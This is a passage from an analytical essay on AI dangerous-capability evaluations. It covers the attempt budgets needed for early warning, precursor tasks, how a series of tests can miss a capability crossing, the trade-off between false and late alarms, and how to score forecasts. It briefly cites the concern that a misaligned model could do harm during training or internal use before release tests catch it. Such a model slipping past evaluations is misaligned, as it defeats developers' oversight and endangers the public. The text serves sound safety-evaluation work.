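Suppose that log-odds rise by 0.5 a month, evaluators test every six months and the attempt budget is 1,000. A system crosses the threshold when its log-odds reach −7.27, which is a p of 0.069%. Log-odds rise by 3.0 between tests, so the warning level has to be −10.27, where p is about 0.0035%. By the usual bound for a run of failures, showing that p is below this level takes about 87,000 attempts without a success.

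| Months of notice needed | Warning level (p) | Clean attempts to exclude it | Cost at $3.81 per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.069% | 4,300 | $16,000 |
| 1 | 0.042% | 7,100 | $27,000 |
| 3 | 0.015% | 19,000 | $74,000 |
| 6 | 0.0035% | 87,000 | $331,000 |
| 8 | 0.0013% | 236,000 | $899,000 |

The last row adds two months to prepare safeguards. The cost per attempt is Irregular's published figure for its cheaper challenge, and a long agent task could cost ten times as much. A smaller test, such as one with 1,000 attempts, would be close to useless as an alarm, because a system exactly at the six-month warning level would have only a 3.4% chance of succeeding even once.

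False successes are also a problem. If the scorer wrongly passes one attempt in 10,000, then 87,000 attempts will produce about nine false successes from a system that can't do the task. The alarm would sound at every test unless someone checked each success first.

The required number of attempts also depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. If log-odds rise by 1.0 a month, six months' notice takes 1.7 million clean attempts. Even that buffer of 6.0 would only just have covered the 5.8 rise on the Firefox exploit test in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

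### Warnings from easier tasks

In practice, the warning therefore has to come from an easier, related task on which success is already common. For an attack on a hardened network, this could be the same attack with one of the network's flaws pointed out. Suppose systems solve the easier task half the time when their p on the dangerous task is 0.0035%. Evaluators can then set the alarm at 50% on the easier task and check it with 100 runs. Near 50%, 100 runs measure log-odds to within about 0.4, which is less than a month of progress in this example. At the same price per run, they cost $381.

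Anthropic's first policy had an alarm of this kind. The company was concerned about models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, so it set the alarm to go off at 50% average success on a list of simpler autonomy tasks.

The saving depends on knowing the gap between the two tasks, which is 10.3 in log-odds here. Evaluators can measure part of it by adding a task of medium difficulty. A system that solves the easy task half the time might solve the medium one in 0.6% of attempts, so 1,700 runs would yield about ten successes. They can't measure the rest until some system succeeds at the dangerous task often enough for them to count its successes, and the warning is no longer needed by then.

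An error in the estimated gap quickly uses up the buffer. If the gap is really 8.3, the crossing comes two months after systems reach 50% on the easier task, instead of the estimated six. With tests every six months, the crossing would then come before the alarm two-thirds of the time. Setting the alarm at 12% on the easier task would allow for an error of this size, but the alarm would sound four months earlier than necessary if the original estimate was right.

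### When the gap is too small

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers have no good grounds for relying on such gaps. They point out that simpler "precursor" abilities can provide a warning only if evaluators can measure them and detect them before the dangerous ability appears. If the gap is smaller than expected, a model can gain the dangerous ability before the next scheduled test. There may also be no gap at all, for example when a single improvement produces both abilities at once. Better elicitation could be such an improvement, even for a model that has already passed its tests.

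The paper offers an argument without data, but two cases described earlier are relevant. In Firefox, the precursor was finding flaws and the dangerous ability was exploiting them. Anthropic warned that the gap between the two wouldn't last, and Mythos Preview closed most of it within about a month. On AISI's 32-step network attack, the precursor was partial progress, and a model completed the attack about two months after the release of Opus 4.6, which got halfway on average.

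Both cases had precursors, so neither shows an ability arriving without warning. They do support the concern about small gaps, since one or two months' notice is of little use to someone who tests twice a year. Typical gaps may be longer than on these two fast-moving tasks. Warning time also depends on the precursor chosen. Evaluators who treated o3's 2025 discovery of a Linux kernel flaw as the warning would have had months more to prepare, but that search was guided and on different software.

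Tracking several precursors of increasing difficulty is therefore safer than tracking one. If the time between systems passing one precursor and the next is shrinking, evaluators can start testing more often before a system passes the hardest. This doesn't help if a breakthrough raises every ability at once. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse, a developer can still catch such a jump by testing each model thoroughly before release. They consider misalignment harder because a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal use, before those tests.

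### How a series of tests can miss a crossing

A crossing can also go unnoticed after it has happened. In the model of detection delays by Bova and colleagues, dangers lie on a single scale from 0 to 10, and the evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects. If the tests' sensitivity, the rate at which they detect a real danger, is a constant k, the chance that a system at level y has crossed a threshold at level T without any test showing it is

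exp(−k × (y − T))

For a threshold at 5 and a system at 10, a k of 0.5 gives 8%. The evaluators also underestimate the danger by about 1/k on average, which is two levels here. Raising k to 2 cuts the average error to half a level.

Where the tests are placed matters as much as how many there are. In one illustration, the threshold lies beyond the level at which the tests become weak, and the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80%. In another, nearly all the testing effort goes into dangers well above the threshold. Evaluators then have a good chance of eventually detecting the crossing, but they do so about one step of AI progress later than with even coverage. They also see little of the trend leading up to it. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers. They also warn that evaluators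 who start late must spend more in less time, with less information about the trend.

Nobody has yet worked out k for a real set of tests, and dangers can't be measured neatly on one scale. For a single task, though, a test's sensitivity follows directly from the number of attempts. If the budget in the example is still 1,000 attempts but evaluators make only 100 every six months, a test on the day of the crossing has a 7% chance of producing a success. Six months later, p is 1.4% and the chance is 75%. There is a 23% chance that both tests find nothing and the evaluators notice the crossing a year late.

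### Why the crossing has a range of dates

If one system fails the test in January and another passes in July, the January test marks the start of the range for the crossing date only if it included about 4,300 attempts, all of them failures. A January test with 1,000 attempts, all failures, is compatible with a p of 0.30%, more than four times the level needed to cross, so the system tested in January may already have crossed.

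Evaluators can narrow the range by re-testing the models that came out between the two tests, if the developer still makes them available. They should use the July set-up for all of them, because otherwise they could mistake better elicitation for a better model. If every model before a certain one fails, and that model and all later ones succeed, the crossing dates from the day the developer first had that model. Until then, recording July as the date makes progress look slower than it was, and a trend fitted to such dates will predict the next crossing too late.

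### False alarms and late alarms

A lower warning level gives more notice but sounds more often for systems that are nowhere near dangerous. If a false alarm costs F, a late one costs L and P is the probability that a crossing is coming before the next test, acting is worthwhile when

P > F / (F + L)

If a late alarm does 20 times as much harm as a false one, the developer should act once P exceeds about 5%. When the alarm only prompts another round of tests, F is small, so a very low P justifies it. Halting training requires a higher P, so it makes sense to start with tests. Google DeepMind's rule does this by making a closer assessment the first step after an alert. Anthropic made a similar change in 2024, when it decided that the autonomy abilities in its first policy didn't by themselves call for stronger safeguards, and turned that threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more evaluation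 and faster preparation.

False alarms add up across tests. If a developer tests six abilities twice a year and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm a year is 46%. After a few of these, people may stop taking alarms seriously. Bova and colleagues list this among the barriers to good testing, and describe how staff facing a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and then run new tests to justify the dismissal. They suggest writing down beforehand what results to expect if the current estimate of danger is right, and what results to expect if it is too low.

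The developer also bears most of the losses from a false alarm, through delayed releases, while other people suffer most of the harm from a late one. A company that counted only its own losses would set its warning level too high. This is a strong reason for someone outside the company to review the level.

### The record so far

Past forecasts have gone wrong for different reasons. The table sorts four of those described earlier by the most likely cause of error.

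| Forecast | Outcome | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues: Cybench at 66% in January 2026, with the best public agents | 82% by the end of 2025 | Trend |
| Pimpale and colleagues: SWE-bench Verified at 90% in January 2028, with a simple agent | 97% by September 2026 | Elicitation |
| Epoch AI's survey: a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its biological, chemical and nuclear risk level to High in 2025 | It did | Definition |
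| Forecasting AI Futures: AI able to help novices acquire known biological weapons by late 2025 | Depends on the judge | Definition |

The causes overlap, since the simple agent's gain on SWE-bench Verified reflects both better models and better use of them. The missed forecast of OpenAI's risk level counts as a problem of definition because the rating depends on the company's caution as well as the model. A forecaster who considered only ability could easily have underestimated the chance.

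*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters, reports that the experts forecast a fivefold rise in the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The rise was conditional on several hypothetical AI abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. In the same year, Forecasting AI Futures reported that models were already outperforming 94% of expert virologists on a test of this kind, with questions from each expert's own specialty. Beating 94% of individuals may or may not amount to matching a top team, so the experts' estimate could depend largely on how someone defines "matching a top team".

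In mid-2025, Active Site ran a trial to test how access to language models affects people's practical laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that superforecasters had predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that the likelihood of such an outbreak would double if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement from using models. Such a result would make a better warning level than a score on a written test because it measures what people can do in the laboratory, but each trial takes much longer to run.

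The forecast about novices came true in 2025 if it is scored by OpenAI's rating. Evidence from laboratory testing that year suggests it did not, but that evidence covers only models that are now well out of date.

The record as a whole also exaggerates forecasters' tendency to predict milestones too late. The milestones that systems have already reached are disproportionately those that came early, and forecasts that were too early appear only as questions that are still open. Scoring the open questions too removes this bias.

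### Scoring a date that hasn't arrived

The usual measure for a yes-or-no question with a deadline is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever the outcome. The 30% forecast for OpenAI's rating scores 0.49.

A forecast of a date needs a score that works before the event happens. Let F(t) be the forecast probability that the crossing happens by time t. If it hasn't happened by today, T, the forecaster gets the logarithm of the probability they gave to that:

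score = ln(1 − F(T))

If it happened between two tests at times a and b, the score is

score = ln(F(b) − F(a))

Scores closer to zero are better. The second formula uses the range directly, so nobody has to invent an exact date. Suppose one forecaster expects an early crossing and another a late one.

| | Early forecaster | Late forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a crossing by month 12 | 50% | 20% |
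| Probability of a crossing by month 18 | 70% | 30% |
| Score at month 12, if no crossing | −0.69 | −0.22 |
| Score at month 18, if it came in months 13 to 18 | −1.61 | −2.30 |
| Score at month 18, if still no crossing | −1.20 | −0.36 |

At month 12 the forecaster who predicted the later date is ahead, and a forecast of "never" would have a perfect score of zero. If the crossing happens in the next six months, the order reverses and "never" scores minus infinity. Interim scores on a single event therefore favour whoever predicts the latest date, so they mean little until some comparable events have happened.

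Forecasters can get results sooner by also stating, every month, the chance of a crossing within the next six months. Each forecast can be scored half a year later, but forecasts from neighbouring months share most of their evidence, so they reveal less about a forecaster's accuracy than separate questions would. Even with separate questions, evidence of accuracy builds up slowly. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of 20 independent events should expect two of them to happen. If the true chance were 20%, two or fewer would still happen 21% of the time, and the record would then look fine even though the forecasts were half the true chance.

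The easier tasks that serve as warnings can also be used to score the forecast. Systems will reach several of those levels before the dangerous one, so a forecaster who publishes a predicted date for each can score the early predictions and correct the fitted trend while there is still time.
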